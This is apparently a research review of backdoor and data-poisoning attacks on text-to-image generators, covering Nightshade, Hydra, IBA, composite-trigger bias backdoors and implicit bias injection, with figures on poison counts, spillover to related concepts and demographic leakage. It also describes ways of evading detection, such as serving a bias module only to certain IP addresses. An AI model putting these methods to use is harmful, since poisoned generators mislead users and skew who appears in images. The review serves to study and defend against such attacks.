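Some triggers work only when the prompt meets another condition. *Awakening the Hydra* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assigns each rare trigger word to one concept. For example, a trigger word might turn a stop sign into a speed limit sign but should do nothing in a prompt about a dog. This resembles the two-word triggers of Naseh and colleagues, except that one of the two words names the thing the attacker wants to replace.

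The requirement becomes harder to meet as the number of backdoors grows, because the model has to keep every pairing separate. Wang and colleagues tested up to 500 pairs of concepts from eight simulated attackers and report an attack success rate of about 95%. They chose triggers that interfered little with one another and included harmless examples in the training. Their sample images show normal results without the matching trigger and no obvious mixing between triggers. But 500 pairs allow 249,500 ways to combine a trigger with the wrong concept, far more than sample images can cover.

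The attack by Jiang and colleagues needs two tampered components. The altered text encoder turns the trigger into an unusual embedding, and the altered denoiser turns that embedding into the attacker's chosen picture. With both components in place, the generated images scored about 0.94 for similarity to that picture, where 1 means identical. With the altered denoiser and a clean encoder, the score was 0.11. The altered denoiser does nothing on its own because a clean encoder doesn't produce the embedding that activates it. When both components are altered, the precision of the trigger still depends on the altered encoder.

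### Sentence forms and word order

Word order matters most when the trigger is a sentence structure. Sentences built like "His dog in the yard barked at the man" activate the IBA backdoor, whatever they are about. In Zhang and colleagues' examples, swapping, adding or deleting words brought back normal images. However, they had used the same three kinds of change as counterexamples, and they don't give a false trigger rate for these changes.

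Replacing words while keeping the grammar is less likely to break the trigger. Zhang and colleagues applied the alterations from Chew and colleagues' defence at a heavy setting, and 35.5% of triggered prompts still produced the target. The same setting also badly damaged ordinary prompts, lowering their CLIP similarity from 23.41 to 13.27. The model had apparently learned something about sentence structure that survived heavy rewording. It is less certain how reliably the model recognises that structure, because Chen and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 66.2% for IBA in their own comparison, compared with the original 97.5%.

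Longer sentence forms also tended to worsen FID on ordinary prompts. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a longer form makes the model associate more unrelated words with the target. If so, adding requirements to a trigger doesn't necessarily make a backdoor more precise.

Even if the false trigger rate is low, people can still activate the backdoor by typing the full trigger by accident. A test would count the resulting picture as a successful attack, not as a false trigger. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing a sentence form that was rare in a large collection of real users' prompts. But their list of triggered prompts includes "The cake on the table smells like chocolate", which someone could easily write without knowing about the backdoor.

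## How poisoning one concept affects related concepts

Poisoning an ordinary word such as "dog" with Nightshade also corrupts the model's images of puppies and huskies. Most of the evidence on how far this effect spreads dates from 2023 and 2024 and comes from Stable Diffusion models that newer generators have since surpassed. Wang and colleagues retested Nightshade in 2026, but on Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the oldest of these models.

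### How few images an attack needs

Generators learn from hundreds of millions of pictures, but few show any one thing. Shan and colleagues counted the nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million images. "Dog" appeared in about 0.1% of captions, and more than 92% of nouns each appeared in less than 0.04%. An attacker therefore has to outweigh only the pictures of one concept and its close relatives. When the researchers trained a generator from scratch on a million images, their Nightshade attack typically succeeded once there were 2% as many poisoned images as clean images related to the concept.

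The Nightshade paper also reports attacks on three published models, including SDXL, in the more common case where a company updates an existing model with new pictures. About 100 Nightshade images made SDXL fail on 85% of requests for the poisoned concept. Reaching the same failure rate with ordinary mismatched captions took about 750 images.

The rest of the prompt made little difference. With 200 poisoned images, the failure rate on SDXL was 89% to 91% for prompts as varied as "a blue dog" and "back view of a dog". Failure rates were still 72% to 90% when the attacker had prepared the images with a different generator from the one under attack. Later training on clean data removed little of the effect. A Stable Diffusion 2 model poisoned with 500 images still failed 84% of the time after an update with 200,000 clean ones.

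### How damage falls with distance

To measure bleed-through, Shan and colleagues calculated the straight-line distance between the text encoder's embedding of the poisoned concept and those of about 2,000 other concepts. Synonyms are usually less than 4.8 apart. They then generated images with the poisoned SDXL model and used a CLIP classifier to check whether each image showed what its prompt described. The table gives the share of images that did not.

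| Distance from the poisoned concept | Number of concepts | 100 poisoned images | 200 poisoned images | 300 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3.0 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3.0 to 6.0 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6.0 to 9.0 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9.0 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

An attack on one concept affected about 70 others (5 + 13 + 52), or 3.5% of those tested. With 200 poisoned images, the closest five failed almost as often as the poisoned concept. The average failure rate across all 70 was about 48%, because most were at distances of 6.0 to 9.0, where the damage was milder.

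The 5% failure rate for concepts more than 9.0 away from the poisoned concept is not a sign of damage, since clean models also failed on up to 8% of images in the researchers' main tests. But the rate is an average over 1,929 concepts, so it can hide exceptions. If 20 concepts failed every time, they would raise it by only about one percentage point.

Adding more poisoned images mainly increased the damage to related concepts. Going from 200 to 300 images raised the failure rate by one percentage point for the poisoned concept, but by 19 points for concepts at a distance of 6.0 to 9.0 from it. With 200 images, choosing poisoned captions that could also mention nearby concepts raised the failure rate at distances of 3.0 to 6.0 from 79% to 90%, while the rate for the poisoned concept fell from 96% to 94%.

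A failure here means only that the classifier recognised something else, so the table doesn't show whether a request for a husky produced a cat, another breed of dog or a shapeless animal. The classifier's list covered 91 objects and 30 art styles, and Shan and colleagues don't explain how it judged the many concepts not on the list.

Some images that passed were also damaged, such as one of a dog with six legs. When the researchers showed people the "correct" pictures of poisoned concepts, participants considered only 40% of them usable after 25 poisoned images and 20% after 50. The damage to related concepts may therefore be greater than the table shows.

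### Spread by association

Distance between embeddings doesn't predict every side effect. After Shan and colleagues poisoned "fantasy art", the model also produced wrong images when asked for a painting by Michael Whelan, a well-known fantasy artist, although the prompt didn't mention fantasy. Its images of dragons changed too. The embeddings of "dragon" and "fantasy art" are far apart because one is a creature and the other is a genre, but many pictures of dragons are fantasy art. Pictures in the style of Van Gogh stayed normal.

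A larger test covered 195 artists and 28 styles. The researchers poisoned a style such as cubism, then asked for "a painting by Picasso" without naming the style. With 200 poisoned images, 91% to 96% of the pictures failed, depending on the model, which is about as high as the rate for the poisoned style itself.

The results include no clean baseline for the artists' names, and a classifier may struggle to assign some artists to a style even when the model is unharmed. But the poison must have caused a good part of the failures, because the failure rate on SDXL rose from 77% with 100 poisoned images to 99% with 300.

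### When distant concepts change too

Wu, Yu and colleagues found much broader side effects in Stable Diffusion 2 (*On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, 2023). They trained the model further on 20 versions of a hateful meme, each captioned "a photo of a cat". The model then produced images resembling the meme for cats, as intended, but also for dogs, trucks and airplanes.

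The researchers suspected that a concept suffers more if the model draws it much like the poisoned one. To test this, they had the clean model make 100 pictures of each concept. They turned every picture into a vector with BLIP, a model that resembles CLIP, and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of pictures from the two concepts:

S(p, q) = (1 / (|I_p| · |I_q|)) Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

Here I_p and I_q are the sets of pictures for concepts p and q, and eᵢ and eⱼ are the vectors of a picture from each set. They call the result conceptual similarity. The higher a concept's score, the more its pictures came to resemble the meme, whether the poisoned word was "cat" or "dog". This evidence is encouraging but weak, because each poisoned word was tested with only three other concepts, which would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six.

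The scores are also hard to interpret. Of the concepts compared with "cat", "truck" scored lowest, but its score was still 60.49%. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that the model represents cats and trucks as fairly similar, which would explain why trucks were affected. But BLIP may give a score of about 60% to almost any two photographs. Scoring many unrelated pairs would show whether it does. Until then, the order of the scores is more informative than their size.

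FID also rose sharply. For one meme, an antisemitic caricature, it went from 40.4 on the clean model to 91.9 after poisoning. Both values come from only 2,000 images, so they are not comparable with the SDXL values below. The damage grew with the number of poisoned images. In one series, FID was 46.8 after training on five and 160.3 after training on 50.

Adding a single clean photograph of a dog to the training set greatly reduced the damage. FID fell from 91.9 to 49.4, and requests for dogs produced dogs again. Images of airplanes and trucks also recovered, although the training set contained no clean pictures of them. The addition slightly weakened the attack, reducing similarity to the meme by 10.92% for dog prompts and 5.39% for cat prompts.

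The clean image had to show something related. When Wu and colleagues used ten pictures of a cartoon car instead, requests for dogs still produced the meme, with a similarity of 80.16%, compared with 81.19% for cats.

### Two measures of how close concepts are

Shan and colleagues measure how close concepts are in the text encoder, while Wu and colleagues compare generated images. Measuring text distance takes much less computation, because a tester can do it for thousands of concepts without generating an image. However, it misses associations such as the one between fantasy art and Michael Whelan. Comparing images might catch that link, since a clean model would presumably generate similar images for both, but Wu and colleagues did not test the method on artists' names.

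Comparing pictures could also produce false alarms. Two pictures may be similar because both show one object in the middle of a plain background, which has little to do with what the model has learned about the objects. The two groups used different models and concepts, and Wu and colleagues don't report embedding distances, so we can't tell which band of the Nightshade table "truck" would be in if "cat" were poisoned. A fair comparison would apply both measures to the same few hundred concepts and check which better predicts the failures.

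### Why the studies disagree about distant concepts

The most likely explanation is the rest of the training data. Wu and colleagues trained repeatedly on the 20 poisoned images alone, with no clean pictures of trucks to preserve what the model had already learned about them. The Nightshade experiments mixed 200 poisoned images with about 100,000 clean ones, so only 0.2% of the images were poisoned. If "dog" was as common there as in LAION-Aesthetic, the mix contained about 100 clean pictures of dogs, half the number of poisoned images. All the pictures of trucks were clean. The recovery after adding one dog photograph also suggests that clean data limits the spread.

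*Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the group that built Nightshade, also found that poisoning one concept had little effect on others. The team trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 20,000 images, 200 of them poisoned. This 1% share was higher than in the SDXL experiment. Even so, when the poisoning made "fish" produce bicycles, for example, requests for a bird still produced a bird.

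This result also makes it less likely that SDXL is simply more resistant than earlier models. The choice of model could still matter, because none of these studies trained the same model on both kinds of data and measured the same concepts.

The wording of the prompts may have made the poisoning seem to spread more widely than it did. In the main experiments by Wu and colleagues, the poisoned captions and the test prompts all had the form "a photo of a ...". The model may have partly linked the meme to "a photo of a", just as the early version of BadT2I responded to fragments of "I love diffusion". The wording can't explain the whole effect, because FID also rose on ordinary image captions, which seldom contain the phrase. Testing prompts such as "a truck on a bridge" would show how much of the effect came from the wording.

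The two groups also measured damage differently. A truck with some features of the meme would raise the similarity score, but a classifier might still label it a truck, and the image would then count as a success. The Nightshade experiment could therefore have missed small changes to distant concepts.

### Poisoning many concepts at once

Clean training data gives less protection when attackers poison many concepts. Shan and colleagues poisoned randomly chosen nouns in SDXL, using 100 images for each. With 250 poisoned nouns, FID rose from 15.0 to 39.6, and the average CLIP similarity between images and prompts fell from 0.33 to 0.24. Random noise would have scored 49.4 and 0.20. Pictures of "a person", "a painting" and "seashell" were visibly worse, although none of these prompts had been poisoned. With 500 to 1,000 poisoned nouns, the pictures looked like noise.

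In these attacks, poisoning 250 nouns with 100 images each required 25,000 poisoned images. That is a fifth of the training data if there were 100,000 clean images, as the main text states, or a third if there were 50,000, as the appendix states. But output quality also fell at a much lower proportion of poison in the generator trained from scratch, where poisoned images for 250 nouns made up about 2.4% of the data and raised FID from 17.2 to 29.3.

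The follow-up study calls this collapse "implosion" and tries to explain it. Ding and colleagues describe training as a matching problem in which the model has to connect a map of captions with a map of images. Their measure of how hard the match is, called alignment difficulty, is

AD = (α/N) Σᵢ D(xᵢ, yᵢ) + ((1 − α)/N²) Σᵢ Σₖ |D_img(xᵢ, xₖ) − D_txt(yᵢ, yₖ)|

where the training data consists of N images x with captions y. The first term is large when images don't fit their captions. The second is large when similar images have dissimilar captions, or the reverse. Each D is a distance between 0 and 1, and α sets the weight of the two terms. The researchers mostly used 0.8.

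Poisoning one concept hardly changes the difficulty. If a share ρ of the training data is poisoned, the difficulty rises by at most about αρ, so poisoning 1% of the data adds no more than about 0.008 to a starting value of 0.441. The model can learn that "bird" means a chandelier about as easily as a true pairing, without needing to change its other concepts.

Ding and colleagues prove that the matching can get harder as more concepts are poisoned, under the simplifying assumption that the clean concepts are well separated. They conjecture that beyond some point the model collapses because it can no longer learn all the contradictory pairings and falls back on a weighted average of them. An average of a dog, a chandelier and a bicycle doesn't correspond to any sensible picture, so the image decoder would produce nonsense. The theory doesn't predict how many poisoned concepts this takes.

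### Testing the explanation

Ding and colleagues then trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 images, with 40 poisoned images for each attacked concept. They counted an image as accurate if its CLIP similarity to the prompt was above 0.236, as it was for 90% of the clean model's images. When 100 concepts were poisoned with mismatched captions, accuracy fell to 65.6% for unpoisoned concepts and 63.8% for poisoned ones. With 500 concepts, the figures were 34.0% and 37.4%. The attack had lost its precision, since unpoisoned concepts fared about as badly as poisoned ones.

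Nightshade-style images, which look normal to people, did less damage. With 500 poisoned concepts, accuracy was 54.8% for unpoisoned concepts and 58.4% for poisoned ones.

Within each type of attack, higher alignment difficulty went with lower accuracy, as the theory predicts, but this pattern didn't hold across the two types. Nightshade-style poisoning of 500 concepts gave a difficulty of 0.465 and an overall accuracy of 56.6%, while mismatched captions for 100 concepts gave a slightly higher difficulty of 0.470 but a better accuracy of 65.4%. A likely reason is that the researchers calculated the difficulty with CLIP. CLIP still represents an altered picture of a dog much like a dog, but the generator's own image encoder represents it as something else, so the formula underestimates the difficulty of the altered data.

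The measure also can't predict how the effects will differ between models, since it depends only on the data. The same poisoned data, with mismatched captions for 100 concepts, cut SDXL's overall accuracy from 88.2% to 56.4%. Stable Diffusion 2.1's accuracy remained at 85.4%, but the share of its images that passed a test of visual appeal dropped from 95.0% to 28.8%, and many were blocks of a single colour. Ding and colleagues suspect that the image encoders or decoders in these two models handle unusual input badly because they were trained on such high-quality pictures.

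It is also unclear whether the number of poisoned concepts or the total amount of poison matters more. In the main experiments both rose together, with the poisoned share going from 8% for 100 concepts to 40% for 500. Two smaller experiments suggest that the total share is not decisive:

- **ImageNet:** The researchers trained a generator further on pictures from 100 categories. When the captions for ten categories were wrong, accuracy was 1.3% for those ten and 72.4% for the rest, against 73.5% on the clean model. So 10% of poisoned data did almost no damage outside its intended categories. When all 100 were wrong, accuracy on other categories fell to 19.0%, but by then the model was seeing no correct captions at all.
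- **CIFAR-10:** This collection has only ten categories. With eight of them poisoned, about a third of the training data was wrong, but the other two categories kept an accuracy of 87.4%. The researchers think that ten simple categories leave few enough pairings for a model to learn them all, including the false ones. The results varied a good deal, however. With only two categories poisoned, accuracy on the other eight was just 62.0%.

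A collapsed model is hard to repair. Ding and colleagues trained one on up to 30,000 additional clean images, and its accuracy rose from 56.6% to 73.3%, still well below the original 90%. Most of the improvement came from the first 10,000 images. The researchers recommend restoring a version saved before the attack, which is possible only if the company has kept one and knows when the poisoning began.

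### The 2026 retest

Wang and colleagues included Nightshade in their tests with eight simulated attackers, who altered the same Stable Diffusion 1.5 model one after another. The table shows FID and how often harmless prompts still produced the right picture, according to human judges and CLIP.

| Concepts poisoned with Nightshade | Correct (human judges) | Correct (CLIP) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
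| 0 | 100.0% | 95.9% | 18.7 |
| 50 | 83.2% | 80.8% | 22.1 |
| 150 | 75.5% | 74.2% | 21.3 |
| 250 | 74.7% | 75.6% | 20.2 |
| 500 | 59.1% | 56.7% | 21.6 |

In the retest, poisoning many concepts again did broad damage, but the pictures did not turn into noise. FID rose by only about three points with 500 poisoned concepts, whereas in the earlier SDXL experiment it rose from 15.0 to 47.4. Many pictures in the retest were apparently realistic but showed the wrong thing, which FID can't detect. The model may also account for some of the difference in FID, since Ding and colleagues had found that SDXL deteriorates faster than Stable Diffusion 1.5.

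The retest's exact figures are uncertain for two reasons. First, Nightshade has no trigger, and Wang and colleagues don't explain which prompts they counted as harmless for it. If some of these prompts named poisoned concepts, part of the loss was the attack's intended effect. Second, they report identical results for another attack, EvilEdit, on three image collections, which is very unlikely for separate measurements.

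Wang and colleagues' own attack, Hydra, did much less damage with the same 500 concepts. Human judges rated 96.6% of its pictures for harmless prompts correct. Because Hydra uses trigger words, the model can learn a false meaning of "stop sign" without losing the ordinary one. Results were similar on newer models, at 96.2% for SDXL and 96.1% for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Wang and colleagues report Nightshade results only for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so we can't tell from their work how far its poison would spread in the newer models.

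Triggers alone did not guarantee low interference. When the researchers kept Hydra's training method but picked the trigger words at random, the share of correct pictures for harmless prompts fell from 98.3% to 45.3% with only 50 poisoned concepts. The attack still succeeded 92.5% of the time.

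## Whether attacks change who appears in the images

An attack on a text-to-image generator can change the apparent gender, skin tone or age of the people in its images. Sometimes this is intended, as when an attacker makes professors female whenever a prompt contains a trigger. The change may then also appear in images from prompts without the full trigger. An attacker with another aim, such as putting a logo on a coffee cup, may also change the people by accident.

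Most measurements of intended changes and leaks come from a 2024 study of Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL. In one case, the leak was three quarters as large as the intended change. There is much less evidence on accidental changes, and it comes from word counts that a 2023 study of brand backdoors published for other reasons. Newer generators have surpassed all of these models.

### Backdoors that target people's appearance

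Naseh and colleagues designed three of their word-pair backdoors to change people's appearance. "Professor" with "cinematic" was meant to produce a woman, "doctor" with "reading" a dark-skinned doctor, and "Chinese" with "eating" an old person. For each backdoor, they trained a model on 400 poisoned images for the pair and, as counterexamples, 400 normal images for each word alone.

They then measured separate bias rates for prompts with both words, with each word alone, and with neither, using 6,000 images per rate. They repeated these measurements on the clean model. They used LLaVA to answer a yes-or-no question about every image, such as "Is the person female?"

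When the prompt contained both words, the share of SDXL images showing a woman rose from 8.6% to 68.5%. For the single prompt "a photo of a professor, cinematic", the share reached 99.4%. In Stable Diffusion 2, the doctor backdoor raised the share of images with a dark-skinned person from 18.2% to 80.8%.

The doctor backdoor still had a clear effect when its 400 poisoned images made up 0.2% of a training set of 200,000 images. Further training on up to 50,000 clean images weakened the effect, but the rate stayed above the clean model's.

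### How much of the change leaks

The leak can be expressed as a share of the intended change:

leak = (rise with one word) / (rise with both words)

Each rise is the attacked model's rate minus the clean model's rate on the same prompts. For "professor" alone, the ratio of the two rises is (59.7 − 14.7) / (68.5 − 8.6), or about 75%.

| Words in the prompt | Clean model | Attacked model | Rise in points | Share of intended rise |
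|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Women (SDXL)** | | | | |
| "professor" and "cinematic" | 8.6% | 68.5% | 60 | 100% |
| "professor" only | 14.7% | 59.7% | 45 | 75% |
| "cinematic" only | 15.8% | 37.9% | 22 | 37% |
| neither | 6.4% | 7.0% | under 1 | 1% |
| **Dark-skinned people (Stable Diffusion 2)** | | | | |
| "doctor" and "reading" | 18.2% | 80.8% | 63 | 100% |
| "doctor" only | 16.6% | 33.9% | 17 | 28% |
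| "reading" only | 9.8% | 31.1% | 21 | 34% |
| neither | 7.3% | 7.7% | under 1 | 1% |
| **Old people (SDXL)** | | | | |
| "Chinese" and "eating" | 43.9% | 68.8% | 25 | 100% |
| "Chinese" only | 32.1% | 42.6% | 10 | 42% |
| "eating" only | 23.1% | 29.8% | 7 | 27% |
| neither | 12.2% | 14.1% | 2 | 8% |

The professor backdoor is the least precise of the three. Prompts that include "professor" but not "cinematic" still produce a woman in about six images out of ten, four times as often as before the attack. Naseh and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, but their main table gives only the average of the two single-word rates, 48.8%, which understates the effect of "professor".

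Comparing the sum of the single-word rises with the rise for the pair suggests what each model learned. For "doctor" and "reading", the single-word rises add up to 39 points, well below the 63 for the pair, so the combination has an effect of its own. For "professor" and "cinematic", they add up to 67 points, more than the 60 for the pair. A model that had only linked each word to women separately could produce similar numbers.

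The rise from 15.8% to 37.9% for "cinematic" alone is harder to interpret. The bias rate counts women as a share of all images, including those without people, such as a cinematic picture of a mountain. The rise could mean that women replaced men, that people appeared in scenes that previously had none, or both. Counting women as a share of only the images that show people would distinguish these effects.

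On unrelated prompts, the rises for gender and skin tone are small enough to be chance. But these rates are averages over general prompts, many of which probably don't ask for a person at all. Naseh and colleagues report no rates for words close to the trigger, such as "lecturer", "teacher" or "scientist". Prompts with these words are the most likely to show the attack's effect spreading further, since poisoning "dog" with Nightshade also damaged pictures of huskies.

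The backdoors that changed gender, skin tone or age leaked more than the study's other three, which produced a bald president in a red tie, Einstein in a top hat, and a yellow wall behind a president. Single words caused 27% to 75% of the intended rise for gender, skin tone and age, compared with 1% to 19% for the others. The reason isn't clear. The clean model already drew yellow walls in about a fifth of its images for the single words, so leakage doesn't simply depend on how often the model draws something anyway. With three backdoors in each group, the difference could also come from the choice of words.

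### Most affected users would not type the full trigger

The leaks matter more because people type one trigger word far more often than both together. Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024) counted the trigger words in about 7 million Midjourney prompts in *Injecting Bias in Text-To-Image Models via Composite-Trigger Backdoors*, an earlier version of the same work. "Doctor" appeared in 12,482 prompts and "reading" in 18,614, but only three contained both. "Cinematic" appeared in over a million and "professor" in 2,399, but none contained both.

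If these users had sent their prompts to the attacked models and received one image per prompt, then at the rates in the table, the doctor backdoor would have added dark-skinned people to about 6,100 images for prompts with only one of the words and to about two images for prompts with both. The professor backdoor would have added women to roughly 233,000 images, all of them leaks and nearly all for prompts with "cinematic". These estimates are rough because the test prompts may not be typical of what people type.

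The version published in 2025, *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models*, suggests that an attacker could pick common word sequences that ordinary users would type by accident. The word pairs with measured rates were uncommon, at least on Midjourney. An attacker who only wants to spread a particular image of doctors or professors might welcome the leaks, since they would reach far more people than the trigger would.

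### What normal examples did and did not fix

Naseh and colleagues also varied the number of normal single-word images in the training sets for the doctor and Einstein backdoors. More normal images led to markedly fewer unwanted changes on single-word prompts. They graph the results without giving the rates, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

They ran no such test for "professor" and "cinematic". The training set already contained 400 normal images for each word, which were not enough to prevent the 59.7% rate, but more normal images might help, as they did for doctors.

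When the researchers increased the number of poisoned images from 50 to 1,600 and kept the normal images fixed, the bias rate rose for the word pair and, more slowly, for single words. An attacker who wants a stronger effect therefore has to accept more bias when the words appear singly or add more normal images.

Some of the leak might come from the normal images rather than the poison. The normal images came from Midjourney, and if they showed more female professors than SDXL usually generates, training on them alone would have raised the rate. Naseh and colleagues compared the attacked models with the original ones, not with a copy trained only on normal images, so they can't rule this out for professors. This explanation is less likely for doctors, because using more normal images lowered the rate.

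### Bias that needs no trigger

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, describe an attack that has no trigger and affects every prompt, so it makes little sense to measure how far it leaks. The attacker adds a small module after the text encoder and leaves the rest of the generator unchanged.

The module works with a direction in the space of embeddings. A language model writes 200 neutral prompts about people and then rewrites each one with adjectives that express the bias. The attacker averages the difference between the two versions:

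v_diff = (1/N) Σᵢ (vᵢ_bias − vᵢ_neutral)

Here vᵢ_neutral and vᵢ_bias are the embeddings of the i-th prompt before and after the rewrite, and N is 200. Adding v_diff to the embedding of a new prompt shifts the picture toward the same bias. The module also adjusts the strength of each part of v_diff to suit the prompt, because a fixed vector changed some pictures too much and others too little.

The researchers mainly tested emotion, on Stable Diffusion 2.1. LLaVA compared pictures from the attacked and clean models and rated the attacked model's picture more negative in 80.2% of cases, against 14.4% when both pictures came from the clean model. For a positive bias, the figure rose from 6.7% to 83.7%. In the negative test, CLIP similarity (0.364, against 0.363 for the clean model) and FID stayed almost the same, so the usual tests for side effects would not have detected the attack.

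Huang and colleagues show sample pictures for gender, culture and religion, including one for the prompt "Two people talk at the table". The pictures suggest that the method can change who appears, but they don't show how often. The emotional bias might also change the people as a side effect, which would be worth measuring. If the model associates "gloomy" with old men, for instance, a direction calculated from such adjectives might make people older and more often male.

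The attack on text encoders in *Rickrolling the Artist* can change people's appearance more directly, by remapping a word such as "male". This change is also intended, but it is easier to notice, because a user who asks for a male nurse and gets something else can see that the picture is wrong. Users have no reason to object when a prompt for a professor produces a woman.

### When the attacker wanted a logo

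Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) tested three new measures of bias in *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. To get models with a known bias, they planted backdoors in four generators so that "burger" would bring up McDonald's, "coffee" Starbucks and "drink" Coca-Cola. They were not trying to change the people in the images, so their results incidentally measure that side effect.

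The researchers generated about 3,690 images per model from gender-neutral prompts, such as "a person wearing a watch" or "a person who is a good CEO". They used BLIP to caption each image and counted the words in the captions. The table shows the counts before and after the attack. The last column gives "woman" as a share of the combined count for the two words.

| Model | "Man" | "Woman" | Share of "woman" |
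|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1,326 → 1,328 | 940 → 974 | 41.5% → 42.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 1,626 → 1,252 | 752 → 822 | 31.6% → 39.6% |
| Kandinsky | 2,033 → 1,141 | 536 → 361 | 20.9% → 24.0% |
| DeepFloyd-IF | 1,392 → 1,261 | 776 → 847 | 35.8% → 40.2% |

The share of women rose in all four models, by 1 to 8 percentage points. The rise in Stable Diffusion 1.5 is small enough to be due to chance, but the rise in Stable Diffusion 2.0 probably isn't.

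Most of the change the backdoor caused must have happened on prompts without a trigger, which had nothing to do with burgers, coffee or drinks. Only 2.4% of the prompts contained a trigger, or about 90 images per model, yet "man" disappeared from 374 captions in Stable Diffusion 2.0 and from 892 in Kandinsky.

It is less certain that the attack changed the people in the images. After the attack, the Kandinsky captions contained "table" 250 more times, "food" 129 more times and "boy" 142 more times. Some pictures may have lost their people, and others may have shown boys instead of men. Counting "boy" together with "man" shrinks the rise in Kandinsky's share of women from about 3 percentage points to 1. The comparison also lacks a model given the same amount of harmless training. Vice and colleagues trained the Kandinsky text encoder for 1,000 passes over the brand images, and that much training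 on any narrow set of pictures could have changed its other images.

There is some evidence that a backdoor designed for another purpose can change the balance of men and women in generated images, but it does not establish that the backdoor caused the change. A proper test would compare the people in images from a model poisoned by an attack such as Silent Branding with those from a control model trained on the same pictures without the logo.

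### Why general measures of bias can miss the shift

Vice and colleagues propose three measures that aren't specific to any one bias. This should help a tester who doesn't know what an attacker changed, but the measures are of little use when the change is in gender.

Their "distribution bias" measures how evenly the words in the captions are spread. It rescales the counts so that the most common word gets 1 and the rarest gets 0, and then takes the area under the curve:

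B_D = Σᵢ (ñᵢ + ñᵢ₊₁) / 2

where ñᵢ is the rescaled count of word i. If a few words dominate, the area is small, which counts as more bias. After the attack, the area grew in all four models on the gender-neutral prompts, and in Kandinsky it doubled from 4.5 to 9.2. By this measure, planting a backdoor made every model less biased. The fall in "man" explains much of the result for Kandinsky. When the most common word becomes rarer, the rescaled counts of all other words go up.

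"Jaccard hallucination" compares the set of words in the prompt, X, with the set in the caption, Y, by averaging 1 − |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y| over all images. For the prompt "a person wearing a watch" and the caption "a man wearing a watch", the two sets share two of four distinct words, not counting "a", so the score is 0.5. The score is the same if the caption has "woman" instead of "man", so a model could replace every man with a woman without changing it.

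The last measure, the "generative miss rate", uses a CLIP classifier to estimate how often an image fails to show what the prompt describes. It also does not detect changes in gender, because an image of a woman matches "a person" as well as an image of a man does. The plain word counts were more informative than any of the three scores.

### Whether a shift reveals tampering

Harmless modifications to a model can suddenly change who appears in its images, so such a change is not a reliable sign of tampering. *DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that nobody had attacked but that developers had made faster, usually by cutting the number of denoising steps from about 30 to four.

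The researchers generated images from 32 prompts about occupations, with 64 random seeds each, and had a vision model label the people. They then scored how much each fast model amplified gender bias compared with its original, where 0 means no change. SDXL-Turbo scored 0.070 (95% confidence interval 0.035 to 0.113), while LCM and Lightning, two other fast versions of SDXL, both scored 0.001. A fast version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored −0.026, so its bias was slightly weaker than the original's.

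For skin tone, they used total variation, the share of images that would have to move to another category to turn one distribution into the other:

TV = ½ Σₖ |P_fast(k) − P_original(k)|

where P(k) is the share of images in category k. Two batches from the same model also differ a little by chance, so Yin and colleagues subtract an estimate of that difference. The adjusted values were 0.111 for Turbo, 0.038 for LCM and 0.016 for Lightning, and the last of these could be zero.

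For an attribute with only two categories, total variation is the difference between the two rates, which allows a rough comparison between the doctor backdoor and Turbo. The full trigger shifted the rate by 0.63, far more than Turbo's total variation of 0.111, but "doctor" alone shifted it by only 0.17. A tester who tried "doctor" without "reading" would see a shift not much larger than one that speeding up a model can cause.

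Random variation can also be mistaken for tampering. In simulations by Yin and colleagues with 11 categories and two identical distributions, the unadjusted distance averaged 0.197, and a test based on it falsely detected a difference 98% of the time. A test based on the adjusted distance still did so 56% of the time. A stricter method, which uses half the sample to find the direction of a change and the other half to measure it, reduced the false positive rate to about 5%. The skin-tone results use the adjusted distance, so the evidence for the smaller shifts is weaker than their confidence intervals suggest.

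The direction of a shift doesn't prove that a model was attacked either. SDXL drew women for 14.7% of the "professor" prompts before the attack and for 59.7% after it, so the attacked model was closer to an even split. A fairness auditor might have counted this as an improvement. Naseh and colleagues point out that the same method could correct a model's biases.

A shift that depends on an odd combination of words would be stronger evidence of an attack, because there is no obvious reason why making a model faster would change the skin tone of doctors much more when they are reading. The doctor backdoor leaves such a pattern, but the professor backdoor doesn't, because the separate effects of its two words add up to more than their combined effect. To find the pattern, a tester also has to know which words and which attribute to check, or use an automated search for unknown biases. With 1,000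 common words there are 499,500 pairs, so testing them all at 6,000 images per pair would take about 3 billion images.

Naseh and colleagues tried an easier task where the defender already knows the trigger. They sorted the models' internal image representations into two clusters and checked which clusters prompts with both words fell into. For doctors, the figures for the two clusters were 28.1% and 70.2% in the attacked model, but the clean model was also uneven, at 42.6% and 58.7%. A defender without a clean copy for comparison would have struggled to tell whether the attacked model's split was suspicious.

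An attacker who controls the service can also avoid the test. Huang and colleagues describe a provider that turns on its bias module only for certain internet addresses. A tester at any other address would receive normal images and find no shift.

### Limits of labelling gender and skin tone

All of these rates depend on a person or model judging how the people in the images look. Because those people don't exist, a label can only record how they appear to a viewer, not their gender identity or ethnic background. Naseh and colleagues call one of their categories "race", but they asked LLaVA, "Do you see a dark-skinned person?" That question measures apparent skin tone, which also depends on the lighting, and an image of a light-skinned doctor with a dark-skinned patient would count as a yes.

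The question about gender allows only "yes" or "no", so the label can't record that a figure is ambiguous or that the picture shows a group. The question also only makes sense if the picture contains a person, which is a problem for prompts such as "a cinematic mountain".

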